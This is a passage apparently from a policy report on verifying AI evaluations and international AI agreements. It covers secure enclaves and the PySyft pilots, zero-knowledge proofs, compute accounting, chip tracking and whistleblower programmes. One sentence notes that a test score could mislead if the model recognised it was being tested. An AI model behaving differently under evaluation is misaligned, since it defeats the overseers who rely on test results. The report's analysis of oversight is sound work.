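*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) lists three checks for step 4. The signature must come from a genuine chip, the software's hash must match that of the version the checker approved, and the statement must be fresh. To test freshness, the checker sends a random number that the chip must include in its signed reply, which prevents an old reply from being reused.

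A hash identifies a program but does not show that it is harmless. An approved program could still email the questions to the developer. The two sides therefore need to read the source code, and anyone should be able to rebuild the program from it and get the same hash. But both sides may want to keep their code secret too, because the company's code for running the model contains trade secrets and the institute's grading code shows what the institute is looking for.

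PySyft, a free software library from the non-profit OpenMined, partly solves this problem. Each side submits its code with the secret parts blacked out, and a companion tool confirms that those parts use only functions from an approved list. These functions perform operations such as adding arrays of numbers and cannot send data anywhere. Each side can also supply a fake model or fake questions so the other can write and test its code. Both sides must approve before anything runs.

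### The PySyft pilots

Outsiders can also use PySyft to query company records. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025) describes a procedure in which a researcher proposes a question, the owner of the records approves it, and the researcher receives only the answer. The research group EleutherAI worked with OpenMined to examine a non-public training dataset this way. The British MPs who asked Anthropic for METR's unredacted assessment could have used this method to ask how many of METR's indicators implied a speed-up above two. They would have received a number without seeing any trade secrets, although Anthropic would still have had to approve the question.

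OpenMined has run two pilots in which an outside body tested a model inside an enclave. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the first, from 2024. Google DeepMind announced the second on 27 August 2026 in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, by Isaac, Messing and Lum.

| | 2024 pilot | 2026 pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Model's owner | Anthropic staff, with a public model as a stand-in | Google DeepMind |
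| Evaluators | staff of Britain's institute | the auditing non-profit AVERI; Singapore's AI safety institute |
| Model | GPT-2, from 2019, at most 1.5 billion parameters | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, size not public |
| Questions | five rows of a public biology dataset | unused prompts from MLCommons, a benchmarking consortium; Singapore's own prompts on harmful content |
| Hardware | Nvidia H100 chip in Microsoft's cloud | one Nvidia H100 chip in Google's cloud |
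| Result | the procedure worked; no published score | the procedure worked with real secrets; no published score |
| Cost | 28 minutes 3 seconds | less than 5% extra computing; no published figure in money |

Nothing in the first pilot was secret, so it tested only the procedure. Moving the files and running the model took 1 minute 11 seconds. People spent the other 27 minutes or so preparing and approving the computation, even though everyone was on the same call.

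The second pilot protected information its owners really wanted to hide. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the evaluators could not see the weights, and Google could not see the prompts or the responses. AVERI's staff decrypted and graded the answers, so more than a score left the enclave. Using human graders was probably wise, since AI graders had often disagreed with people in the international network's tests. The figure of less than 5% comes from Nvidia's earlier measurements of its own chip, not from the pilot.

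Google's announcement presents the secrecy as something both sides can verify cryptographically. The technical paper is more guarded. In it, Trask and colleagues concede three gaps:

- Google's software for running the model included proprietary parts that AVERI could not inspect. AVERI knew this and accepted it.
- Outsiders could not rebuild the enclave's operating system and get an identical copy, because each build includes private signing keys.
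- Google's own service signed and checked the attestation.

In the pilot, Google owned the model, the cloud and the service that verified the enclave. The pilot is good evidence that an enclave can stop test questions from accidentally entering training data. It is much weaker evidence that one can stop a developer determined to cheat, and it falls well short of the highest audit assurance levels, which Brundage and colleagues consider infeasible for now. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had also been on sale since 2025, so the pilot did not test an unreleased model.

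Larger models will be harder to evaluate this way because they run on many chips at once, and the timing of messages between the chips could reveal details of the model even if the messages are encrypted. Staff time is the bigger obstacle for now, because lawyers have to agree on terms and engineers have to review code. Standard contracts and reusable software would help most with this. The American testing body, CAISI, has agreed to research such evaluations with OpenMined, according to its parent agency, NIST.

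Enclaves could particularly help countries that now receive conclusions they cannot check. Kenyan testers, for example, could run Swahili prompts on an unreleased model without travelling to London, receiving the weights or showing the developer their prompts. They would still need the developer's consent or a law requiring the developer to give them access.

### Proofs that do not depend on a chip

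A zero-knowledge proof can show, without an enclave, that a particular model produced a particular answer. The developer first publishes a commitment to the weights. It then rewrites the model's calculation as a huge set of equations in whole numbers and proves that it knows values that satisfy them all.

Much of a language model's computation consists of long sums, and a method called sumcheck can verify a sum of 2³⁰ terms, about a billion, in 30 rounds. In each round, the developer states a short formula and the verifier tests it at a random point. A false formula of degree 2 agrees with the true one at two points at most, so a verifier who picks from two billion points will miss it at most about once in a billion tries. As in the warhead test, cheating fails because the cheater cannot predict the verifier's random choice.

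Checking a proof usually takes seconds, but producing one takes a lot of computation. AI chips are fast because they calculate with short, rounded numbers, whereas a proof needs exact arithmetic and must account for every intermediate value. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) collects reported figures for how much computation proofs require.

| What the proof shows | Model size (parameters) | Reported cost |
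|---|---|---|
| one pass over a text of 2,048 tokens | 13 billion | 803 seconds on one A100 chip |
| generated text | 270 million | about 0.7 to 0.9 seconds per token on ordinary processors |
| generated text | 31 billion | about 0.02 seconds per token on one H100 chip |
| one step of fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) | 3 to 13 billion | 122 to 249 seconds, about 1,000 times the step itself |
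| the model's error on 512 tokens chosen by an auditor | 13 billion | 131 seconds for the operations the proof covers |

The systems differ in hardware and security settings, so the rows are not strictly comparable. Results for the same system also vary with the set-up. Xia and colleagues ran the first system on a 7-billion-parameter model and estimated 25.5 minutes for a full pass, nearly twice the published time for the larger model.

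These proving times are already manageable for a test of limited size. Suppose a model writes 500 answers of 300 tokens each, or 150,000 tokens. The proofs would take about 16 hours at the first system's rate of 0.39 seconds per token, and about 47 minutes at the rate the vendor Attestable gives for the 31-billion-parameter model.

Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, estimates that such proofs need another five to ten years of research before large-scale use. That may be too pessimistic for occasional tests if Attestable's speed carries over to frontier models, but it seems more reasonable for proving every answer given to a billion users. These proofs also hide less than an enclave does. They protect only the developer's secrets, because the developer runs the model and so sees the evaluator's questions.

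Proving a whole training run is much further from being practical. If the proof took 1,000 times as much computation as the training, proving a three-month run would take the same hardware nearly 250 years. The published systems cover only fine-tuning, and mostly a form that changes a small add-on to the model.

Proving something about the finished model takes less computation. The last row of the table shows such a proof, and the computation it needs does not depend on how long the training took. This could suit the limits that OpenAI's chief scientist proposed, which are based partly on a model's error in predicting text. A developer could commit to a model, receive a passage from an inspector and prove that the model's error on it was still above the limit, without revealing the weights. The developer would have a motive to submit a weaker model than its best, so the inspector would need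 another way to know which model to test.

Random checks can replace a full proof. In *Trusting What You Cannot See*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) divide fine-tuning into blocks, each covering a few layers of the model and a few training steps. As the company trains the model, it sends hashes of the values at the edges of each block to its client. Later the client picks some blocks at random, and an enclave recalculates them and compares the results. Each block fits in an enclave even when the whole model doesn't. Xia and colleagues report that a system of this kind lengthened training by 11 to 36%.

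If a company breaks the rules in 5% of the blocks, 60 random checks will catch it with a probability of 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%. If it breaks them in one block out of 10,000, the probability falls below 1%. Spot checks therefore suit violations that take a lot of computing, such as training for much longer than declared, but would probably miss one short session on forbidden data.

### Adding up figures that nobody reveals

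When several parties each hold secret numbers, they can use secure multi-party computation to calculate a joint result without revealing those numbers to each other or to a central office.

Suppose three developers want to know how many near misses they had in total last year. Developer A had 12, B had 5 and C had 20. Each developer splits its number into three shares. It picks the first two at random between 0 and 999, then chooses the third so that the three shares add up to its number when the thousands are ignored. A, for instance, splits 12 into 417, 830 and 765, which add up to 2,012.

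| | Share for A | Share for B | Share for C | Secret number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From A | 417 | 830 | 765 | 12 |
| From B | 602 | 91 | 312 | 5 |
| From C | 158 | 975 | 887 | 20 |
| Sum of the column | 177 | 896 | 964 | 37 |

Each company keeps one of its own shares and sends one to each of the others. It then adds the share it kept to those it received and announces the result. The three announcements, 177, 896 and 964, add up to 2,037, so the total is 37. B has seen only one of A's shares, 830. A picked that share at random, so it was equally likely whatever A's number was.

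The total still reveals some information. A can subtract its own 12 and learn that B and C had 25 between them. If B and C share their numbers with each other, they can work out A's number exactly. The method also doesn't check the inputs. If B had 50 near misses but entered 5, the total would be 45 too low and useless to the companies.

Sums like this take almost no computing power and could run today. According to Bicakci, running a large language model this way is impractical by several orders of magnitude, and so is running one under homomorphic encryption, which calculates directly on encrypted data. Governments may also prefer an enclave for more complicated statistics. The Government Digital Service's *Using privacy enhancing technologies to enable international data sharing* (2025) describes a cross-border pilot in which an enclave added up totals from each site, so neither side saw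 the other's raw numbers.

### How the methods compare

| Method | What stays hidden | Who must be trusted | Readiness for frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test in an enclave | weights and questions | the chip maker, whoever has physical access to the machine, and reviewers of the software | pilot on one chip; wider use perhaps two to three years away |
| Zero-knowledge proof of a model's answers | weights | no chip maker; someone must confirm that the model is the right one | demonstrated up to 31 billion parameters |
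| Zero-knowledge proof of training | weights, and training data if the system hides it | the same | single fine-tuning steps only |
| Recorded hashes with random checks | weights | the chip maker | fine-tuning of medium-sized models |
| Secure multi-party computation | each party's numbers | the other parties not to collude, and everyone to enter true figures | ready for sums; impractical for running a model |

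The estimate of two to three years for enclaves comes from Ansari. He found that none of the four large providers he examined offered attested enclaves through its ordinary AI service, and he attributes this to their product decisions, since the technology exists. Enclaves are the obvious choice for a government that wants results on unreleased models soon, but it has to accept the hardware's weaknesses.

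### Chips that one side does not trust

An attestation is only as trustworthy as the manufacturer's assurance that the chip is genuine. Intel, AMD and Nvidia are American companies, and Chinese officials would reasonably fear that the US government could make one of them forge a signature or add a backdoor for reading the chip's memory. American officials would have the same fear about Huawei. Baker and colleagues list untrusted suppliers among the severe security problems of checks built into AI chips, and note that states might have to replace insecure chips.

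Running the same test on chips from both countries would make the score harder to fake, because both manufacturers would have to cheat in the same way. But it would also give both manufacturers a chance to steal the weights. A zero-knowledge proof avoids this dilemma, since the verifier can check it on any computer.

Anyone with physical access to the machine is also a threat. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University published an attack called TEE.fail. Using equipment that cost less than $1,000, they tapped the connection between a server's processor and its memory and extracted the secret keys that sign attestations, which would let someone fake an enclave. This matters most when the developer being tested, or its cloud division, runs the building. It would be safer to put the machine in a room that both sides guard, much as inspectors and hosts put seals on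 nuclear equipment.

### What repeated answers reveal

Several answers can together reveal private data, even though each may be harmless alone. If developers A, B and C publish a combined total of 37, and a later total without C is 17, anyone can work out that C had 20. The same subtraction works on hospital records or training data. Someone who asks how many documents meet a condition, then asks again with one document left out, learns whether that document met it.

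The British pilot guarded against this by hiding any result below 5 and adding random noise to the others, with a setting of ε = 1. At this setting, adding or removing one person's record can change the probability of any published result by a factor of at most e, about 2.7. For a simple count, the noise typically shifts the result by about 1. The protection weakens with each question because these factors multiply. After ten questions about the same person, the maximum factor is e¹⁰, about 22,000. If the system drew fresh noise every time, someone who asked the same question 100 times could average the answers and reduce the typical error to about 0.1. A system therefore has to limit the total number of questions, including those from people who may be working together.

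Adding random noise to a total hides one patient among thousands much better than it hides one developer among three. Hiding whether developer C had 20 near misses or none would require a typical error of about 20, which would make a total of 37 useless. Developers could combine several years of figures or include more companies, but with so few developers, an exact total will always reveal something about the individual figures.

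Scores from an enclave leak very little information. A score out of 500 has 501 possible values and carries less than 9 bits of information, while the weights of a 100-billion-parameter model take up more than a trillion bits. A dishonest evaluator could still write grading code that hides information about the model's design in the last digit of the score. Reviewing the code and limiting the number of runs would deal with most of this risk. Releasing the model's full answers is riskier, because a competitor could use them to train its own model, a technique called distillation.

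### A correct proof about the wrong model

All these methods can show that a computation ran as stated, but they cannot show that it was the right one to run. Bicakci notes that attestation confirms which model and rules produced a decision, but not that the decision was good. In the biological test, a correctly computed score of 98.6% could still mislead the institute if the questions were too easy, if the model recognised that it was being tested, or if the company ran the test 20 times with different settings and submitted the best result. The institute could prevent the last of these by requiring the company to register every run in advance.

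The company could also commit to the wrong model, submitting a cautious version for testing and selling a different one. The hash would still match. This is the same problem as the dummy reference warhead. Xia and colleagues describe a subtler version, in which a provider keeps the advertised number of parameters but chooses weights that make most of the calculation redundant. The proof is valid, but the customer is in effect getting a much smaller model. A developer under an international limit would have the opposite motive. It would want to prove something true about a weak model while secretly using a stronger one, which only monitoring of whole data centres could expose.

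For models on sale, the institute could copy the warhead inspectors who take their reference from a missile in service. It would buy access through ordinary accounts, collect a few hundred answers and then ask the company to prove that the committed model wrote them. The company would not know which answers the institute would pick, so it would have to use the committed model for everyone or risk discovery. It would also have to keep records that let it repeat each calculation exactly, including the model's random choices. Certificates attached to every answer would be more convenient, but Ansari estimates that those are also five to ten years away.

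## Checking that shared information is true and complete

Suppose the United States and China agree to declare every training run that uses more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and the United States declares two runs for the year. Chinese officials would want to know whether those runs took place as described and whether any others were left out. Cryptographic proofs may one day confirm that the two declared runs took place as stated, but they cannot show that there was no third.

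Baker and colleagues split each of these questions in two, so inspectors would have to establish four things:

- The declared work took place as stated. For example, the declared data and code really produced this model.
- The declared work followed the rules. For example, the model passed a required safety test.
- Known data centres did no other large jobs.
- No large data centre or scattered collection of chips is missing from the declaration.

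They consider only work that occupies thousands of advanced chips for months, so inspectors would have no reason to look at laptops or small research clusters. A government that wanted to cheat would try to evade the weakest of the four checks. If inspectors had a 95% chance of catching the first three kinds of violation but only a 20% chance of finding a secret data centre, a careful cheat would build a secret data centre and have a 20% chance of being caught.

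Omissions are harder to detect than false statements because checking the records in a declaration can expose a false one but can't prove that the declaration is complete. In the 1980s, for example, IAEA inspectors regularly confirmed that Iraq's declared nuclear material was where it should be. After the 1991 Gulf War, they learned that Iraq had been running a secret enrichment programme, partly in other buildings at a site they visited. The agency later adopted a stronger model agreement that gives inspectors more information and access to undeclared places.

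### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification. Each could in principle cover all four points alone, and using several would give some protection if one failed.

| Layer | What inspectors learn | What it could expose | Available now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | which programs, models and data the chips processed | almost everything, if the security fails | partly; current features are probably too weak for use between rivals |
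| Network taps | data that passes between chips, or in and out of a data centre | model inputs and outputs, perhaps training methods | no; designs and early prototypes |
| Analog sensors | power use, temperature and other physical signs of activity | how busy a data centre is, perhaps with what kind of work | meters exist, but reliable ways to interpret them do not |
| Whistleblower programmes | what employees choose to report | whatever they disclose | yes |
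| Interviews | what employees say when questioned, and where they contradict each other | the same, and which employees know secrets | yes |
| National intelligence | what informants, intercepted messages and computer espionage reveal | anything an agency can find, relevant or not | yes, for states with strong agencies |

Chip features would give the most precise evidence, but a design flaw may be impossible to repair after the chip is made. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing four million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Governments could instead add taps and sensors to existing data centres and choose suppliers they trust. But the most thorough taps would require redesigning the hardware around the chips, and sensors show only that chips are working. To find out what the chips are doing, inspectors would also need a small computing cluster, which both sides would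 guard, to rerun parts of the declared work.

The three layers that rely on people or spying need no new technology. They also strengthen the technical layers, because falsifying a technical record usually takes several people, any of whom might reveal it. But the six layers are not fully independent. A government that can keep its engineers silent will probably defeat both whistleblowing and interviews.

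*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out that arms treaties from SALT I to New START allowed each side to monitor the other with its own satellites and other technical means, and forbade interference with them. Most countries could not monitor AI this way. Baker and colleagues suggest that they might rely on the United States to watch China and on China to watch the United States. That works only while the two remain rivals on the matter in question, because if both quietly tolerated each other's violations, a country such as Kenya would not learn about them.

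### Checking a sample of records

A training run can produce far more records than inspectors could ever check, so they would pick some at random. If 1% of the records are false, the chance of finding at least one among 300 is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%.

The number of checks inspectors need is almost the same for a hundred thousand records as for a hundred million. It depends much more on the share of records that are false. If only 0.1% are false, 300 checks have a 26% chance of finding one, and inspectors need about 3,000 checks to raise that chance to 95%.

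Cankaya (2026) points out in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* that even a low chance of detection can deter cheating if the loss from being caught is much larger than the gain from cheating. To illustrate with invented numbers, a 26% chance of losing 400 points outweighs a gain of 60.

Honest records can also fail a check, because chips and software sometimes malfunction. If this happened to one honest record in 10,000, a daily check of 300 records would raise a false alarm on about 3% of days, or roughly 11 times a year. Cankaya warns that an agreement would soon collapse if inspectors treated every fault as a violation, but that cheats could pass off violations as technical faults if inspectors excused every fault.

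A larger second sample can often show whether failed checks reflect false records or just ordinary errors. If 1% of the records are false, another 3,000 checks should turn up about 30 failures, whereas ordinary errors alone will usually produce none or one. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors ask for an explanation first, then investigate, then demand closer monitoring or a temporary pause. Governments would have to agree on these steps in advance, since neither side will want to work them out during a dispute.

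### Accounting for computing power

Inspectors cannot find unrecorded work by sampling records. To look for undeclared work in a known data centre, they can compare how much work its chips could have done with how much the owner declared.

Take a data centre with 10,000 chips, each able to perform 10¹⁵ operations a second. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so assume they achieve 40% of this speed. Thirty days contain about 2.6 million seconds, which gives

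10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 2.6 × 10⁶ ≈ 10²⁵ operations.

If the declared runs add up to 8 × 10²⁴ operations, about a fifth of the month's computing, or roughly 2 × 10²⁴ operations, is unexplained. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate that DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, so two such months would leave enough unexplained computing for another training run of that size.

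The gap could also have an innocent explanation, because the 40% is only an estimate. Baker and colleagues note that utilisation can range from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the job, the hardware and the programmers' skill.

| Actual utilisation | Total operations in 30 days | Left unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| 31% | 8.0 × 10²⁴ | almost nothing |
| 40% | 1.04 × 10²⁵ | 2.4 × 10²⁴ |
| 50% | 1.30 × 10²⁵ | 5.0 × 10²⁴ |

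Developers may also count operations differently from inspectors. During training, chips often recalculate intermediate results because storing them would be slower. If the company counted each operation once but its chips repeated 30% of them, the declared 8 × 10²⁴ operations would become 1.04 × 10²⁵ and the gap would disappear. Inspectors could test this explanation by repeating a small part of the run on similar chips.

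Better meters will not remove the uncertainty on their own. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) found that power readings alone limit undeclared work only weakly, but that inspectors with much fuller access could narrow the uncertainty to about 6% of a machine's capacity.

Even a small percentage error matters in a large data centre. An error of 5% amounts to about 5 × 10²³ operations a month with 10,000 chips, and 5 × 10²⁵ with a million, which is five times the EU's threshold for its strictest duties. Compute accounting therefore suits agreements that limit only the very largest training runs, and those limits will become harder to check as data centres grow.

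### Inspecting data centres and tracking chips

Inspectors also need to check that the number of chips is right. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think governments could begin physical inspections immediately. Inspectors would count the chips and install cameras to detect any removals. At one minute for each server of eight chips, one person could count 10,000 chips in about 21 hours. A million chips would take about 2,100 hours, more than a year of ordinary working time, so a team would probably count a random sample and rely on cameras and seals for the rest. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also rates inspections as ready for use but labour-intensive, and notes that they cannot provide continuous monitoring.

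Managed access would let the host shield unrelated secrets during such a visit, but no visit can cover a data centre that nobody has declared. Scher and Thiergart would look for missing chips instead of secret buildings. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country has bought 500,000 advanced chips. It declares 470,000 in data centres and can show that it scrapped 20,000. The other 10,000 could perform 10²⁵ operations in a month, so inspectors would ask where they are.

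This bookkeeping is easier for AI chips than for many nuclear goods. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, many steps in making advanced chips involve only one to three companies, while goods under nuclear export controls have between 6 and 59 manufacturers. The main difficulty is chips sold before tracking began, because governments would have to reconstruct who bought them and where they went. Countries may also refuse to let foreigners trace their property. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) surveys tracking and inspection methods but assesses only their technical feasibility, leaving out such legal, commercial and sovereignty objections.

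None of this would reveal much about research into better training methods, which takes relatively few chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* describes such work as harder to detect than the activities that earlier arms treaties limited. An agreement to restrict research would have to rely mostly on people.

### What could start soon

Scher and Thiergart agree with Baker and colleagues that whistleblower programmes and interviews could begin with little preparation. Scher and Thiergart put more weight on inspections, arguing that access to a site can often replace technology that does not yet exist. Baker and colleagues treat inspections for undeclared clusters as only a supplement, because inspectors must first know where to look. Both views are reasonable, since inspections are the best method available for checking known data centres but a poor way to find unknown ones.

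Scher and Thiergart thought that most of the remaining methods need years of research, but that one might need only small changes to existing equipment. This method limits the speed of connections between groups of chips. During training, chips in different parts of a data centre exchange enormous amounts of data, whereas a model that answers questions mostly sends and receives text. If the connections are slow enough, the groups can serve users but cannot efficiently train a large model together. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* reports experiments on AI chips in which such limits separated training from answering questions. The hardware firm Amodo built a prototype in 2026.

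Network taps are at an earlier stage. Cankaya proposes recorders that inspectors could add to existing data centres. The host would keep the confidential records and the inspectors would receive only fingerprints of them, so that the inspectors could later demand a random selection of the records for checking in a sealed room. He wants the equipment to cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a device for the link between a data centre and the outside world, and estimates that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration model in a few months. These are designs and laboratory work, and no pair of rival governments has announced a field trial in a working data centre.

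Export controls give governments a chance to test verification methods. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes video inspections of foreign data centres, checks on whether a buyer's stated use fits its business, and audits of how much computing power cloud providers supply to each customer. The US government would benefit from these checks immediately and could reuse the successful ones in a later agreement. Chinese officials might well distrust methods that began as a way to keep chips from China, so they would need to take part in any redesign.

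Few Chinese specialists work on verification for AI treaties. In *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, Cankaya described the Chinese community in this field as "essentially nonexistent" after one meeting of researchers. Since then, Chinese and Western scholars have published at least one joint paper on the subject, Shih, Song and colleagues' *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (24 November 2026), which calls for further tests and for talks with officials and companies. Engineers also need to know what to build. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, Amodo asks companies and governments to say which claims matter most, since some tools can check only one claim.

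### Protecting whistleblowers abroad

Large AI projects involve many potential witnesses. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. If 300 people know of a violation and each independently has a 1% chance of reporting it, there is a 95% chance that at least one will. If only ten people know, the chance falls below 10%. Fear or loyalty can silence a whole team at once, and teams may shrink as AI does more of the work.

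Financial rewards can encourage people to report violations. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices financial markets, pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects with their help. It has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) reports that the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which has passed the US Senate, would offer similar rewards for information about illegal chip exports. The paper also notes that one state's programme cannot easily reach people who work for another state's government.

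The law is also much less helpful to people who report abroad. California's SB 53 protects certain employees who warn federal authorities, the state's attorney general or their own managers about catastrophic risks, and American trade-secret law gives immunity to people who confidentially report a suspected crime to federal, state or local officials. Neither law mentions foreign authorities. In China, giving state secrets to foreigners is a serious crime. An engineer in either country who told an international inspectorate about a secret training run that violated a treaty could therefore go to prison, unless the treaty required both states to change their laws.

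A government may ignore legal protections for whistleblowers. In 1986 Mordechai Vanunu, a former technician at an Israeli nuclear site, gave a British newspaper details and photographs of the country's weapons programme. Israeli agents lured him from London to Rome, abducted him and took him to Israel, where he spent 18 years in prison.

Baker and colleagues propose a programme that would make reporting less dangerous:

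1. The developer regularly sends relevant employees to a nearby office that the inspectors guard.
2. All visits last equally long, so their length does not reveal who has reported something.
3. Each employee privately reads the parts of the declaration that concern their own work and can say whether they are true. The inspectors do not see the text.
4. Both governments agree beforehand what the inspectors may ask. Employees may describe a violation but may not hand over models, data or code.
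5. The inspectors pay a reward only if other evidence confirms the report, which discourages false accusations.

Whistleblowers could also receive asylum, and *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* suggests extending it to their families, which is important because a government can punish relatives who stay behind. But asylum helps only people who can leave the country. The regular visits are probably the most useful part of the plan because everybody goes, including those with nothing to report. The visits require the host's consent, but a state that refused them after signing an agreement would arouse suspicion.

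### Espionage and power over other countries' AI

Every layer gives somebody access they could abuse, as the United States did when it used weapons inspections in Iraq for espionage. Baker and colleagues recommend several safeguards for equipment. Both countries would use the same simple, published designs, and each could take apart a random sample of the devices in its own data centres. The host would limit how much information the devices could send out. Inspectors could read the sensors on site under supervision, as the IAEA does with some of its instruments.

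Software could give inspectors only a yes or no, which reveals very little. Human auditors who follow up suspicious results would find more violations but also see more secrets. A sensible compromise would be to start with automatic checks and admit auditors only if a check fails, on terms both sides agreed to in advance.

Control over chips could be more dangerous than espionage. Engineers may one day make chips that stop working unless an inspectorate regularly renews their licence. This would enforce an agreement as well as verify it, but whoever issued the licences could shut down another country's AI in a political dispute. Baker and colleagues would require several parties to approve any shutdown. That protects a country from one hostile government, though it might also let a violator's ally block action. Under their milder alternative, each country would license its own chips, and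 inspectors could see every licence but not refuse one.

The threshold for monitoring determines how many people an inspectorate has power over. Baker and colleagues would start monitoring at thousands of advanced chips, which would affect few organisations. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would apply to many universities and small firms. The United States and China would initially control the treaty's executive council. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their plan could lead to leaked secrets and make some forms of authoritarian abuse possible, but they consider uncontrolled development of superintelligence more dangerous. Readers who doubt this have good reason to prefer the higher threshold.

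Interviews also create a risk within countries, because a government could use lists of AI researchers and their interview answers to monitor its critics. For this reason, Baker and colleagues advise against developing better lie detectors. Existing lie detectors would not help much, since scientists have not established that polygraphs are reliable for screening staff.

States may trust a neutral inspectorate more than a rival's officials, but it would take longer to set up and have no spies of its own. Uppsala University (2026) favours a new body modelled on the OPCW, but warns that the OPCW's seven-year limit on service drives out experienced staff. It also warns that an AI inspectorate would have to revise its methods continually because capabilities change every 6 to 24 months.

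### Starting before verification is ready

Governments can start exchanging information before all this is in place. A warning about a flaw is useful if the recipient can test for the flaw, and the recipient can check whether a shared safety test works by trying it. The planned US-China incident channel has no verification, and Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* predicts that a flexible set of technical and political contacts will develop over one to two years, rather than a single arms-control treaty.

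Advance notice of large training runs is harder to check, because the recipient cannot easily tell whether a notice is missing. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* suggests that two states would still plausibly want such notices if both expect AI development to continue, neither expects a small lead to bring lasting dominance, and the harm from a panicked response to a surprise would outweigh the benefits of secrecy. A state that believes the next model could decide the race has a strong reason to leave that model's training run undeclared while declaring its others.

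An unverified exchange can also mislead. Khrushchev's boasts about missiles helped drive an American build-up, and the Soviet Union made declarations about its biological activities while hiding its biological weapons programme. Governments should therefore compare unverified statements with other evidence and not give up anything important in return for them.

Rules on military exercises in Europe show how states can share information first and add verification later. In 1975, 35 states promised in Helsinki to announce manoeuvres of more than 25,000 troops at least 21 days ahead, but nobody had a right to inspect them. In 1986 the same states agreed in Stockholm to lower the threshold to 13,000, give 42 days' notice and accept inspections they could not refuse. American officers inspected a Soviet exercise near Minsk the following year. Part of the reason for the change was that Mikhail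 Gorbachev, who had come to power in between, was much more willing to admit inspectors. But by then both sides also had agreed categories and eleven years of routine notices to build on. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) recommends that governments prepare similarly for AI by setting up an incomplete system now, with the legal powers and precedents that would let them close its gaps quickly once they wanted to.
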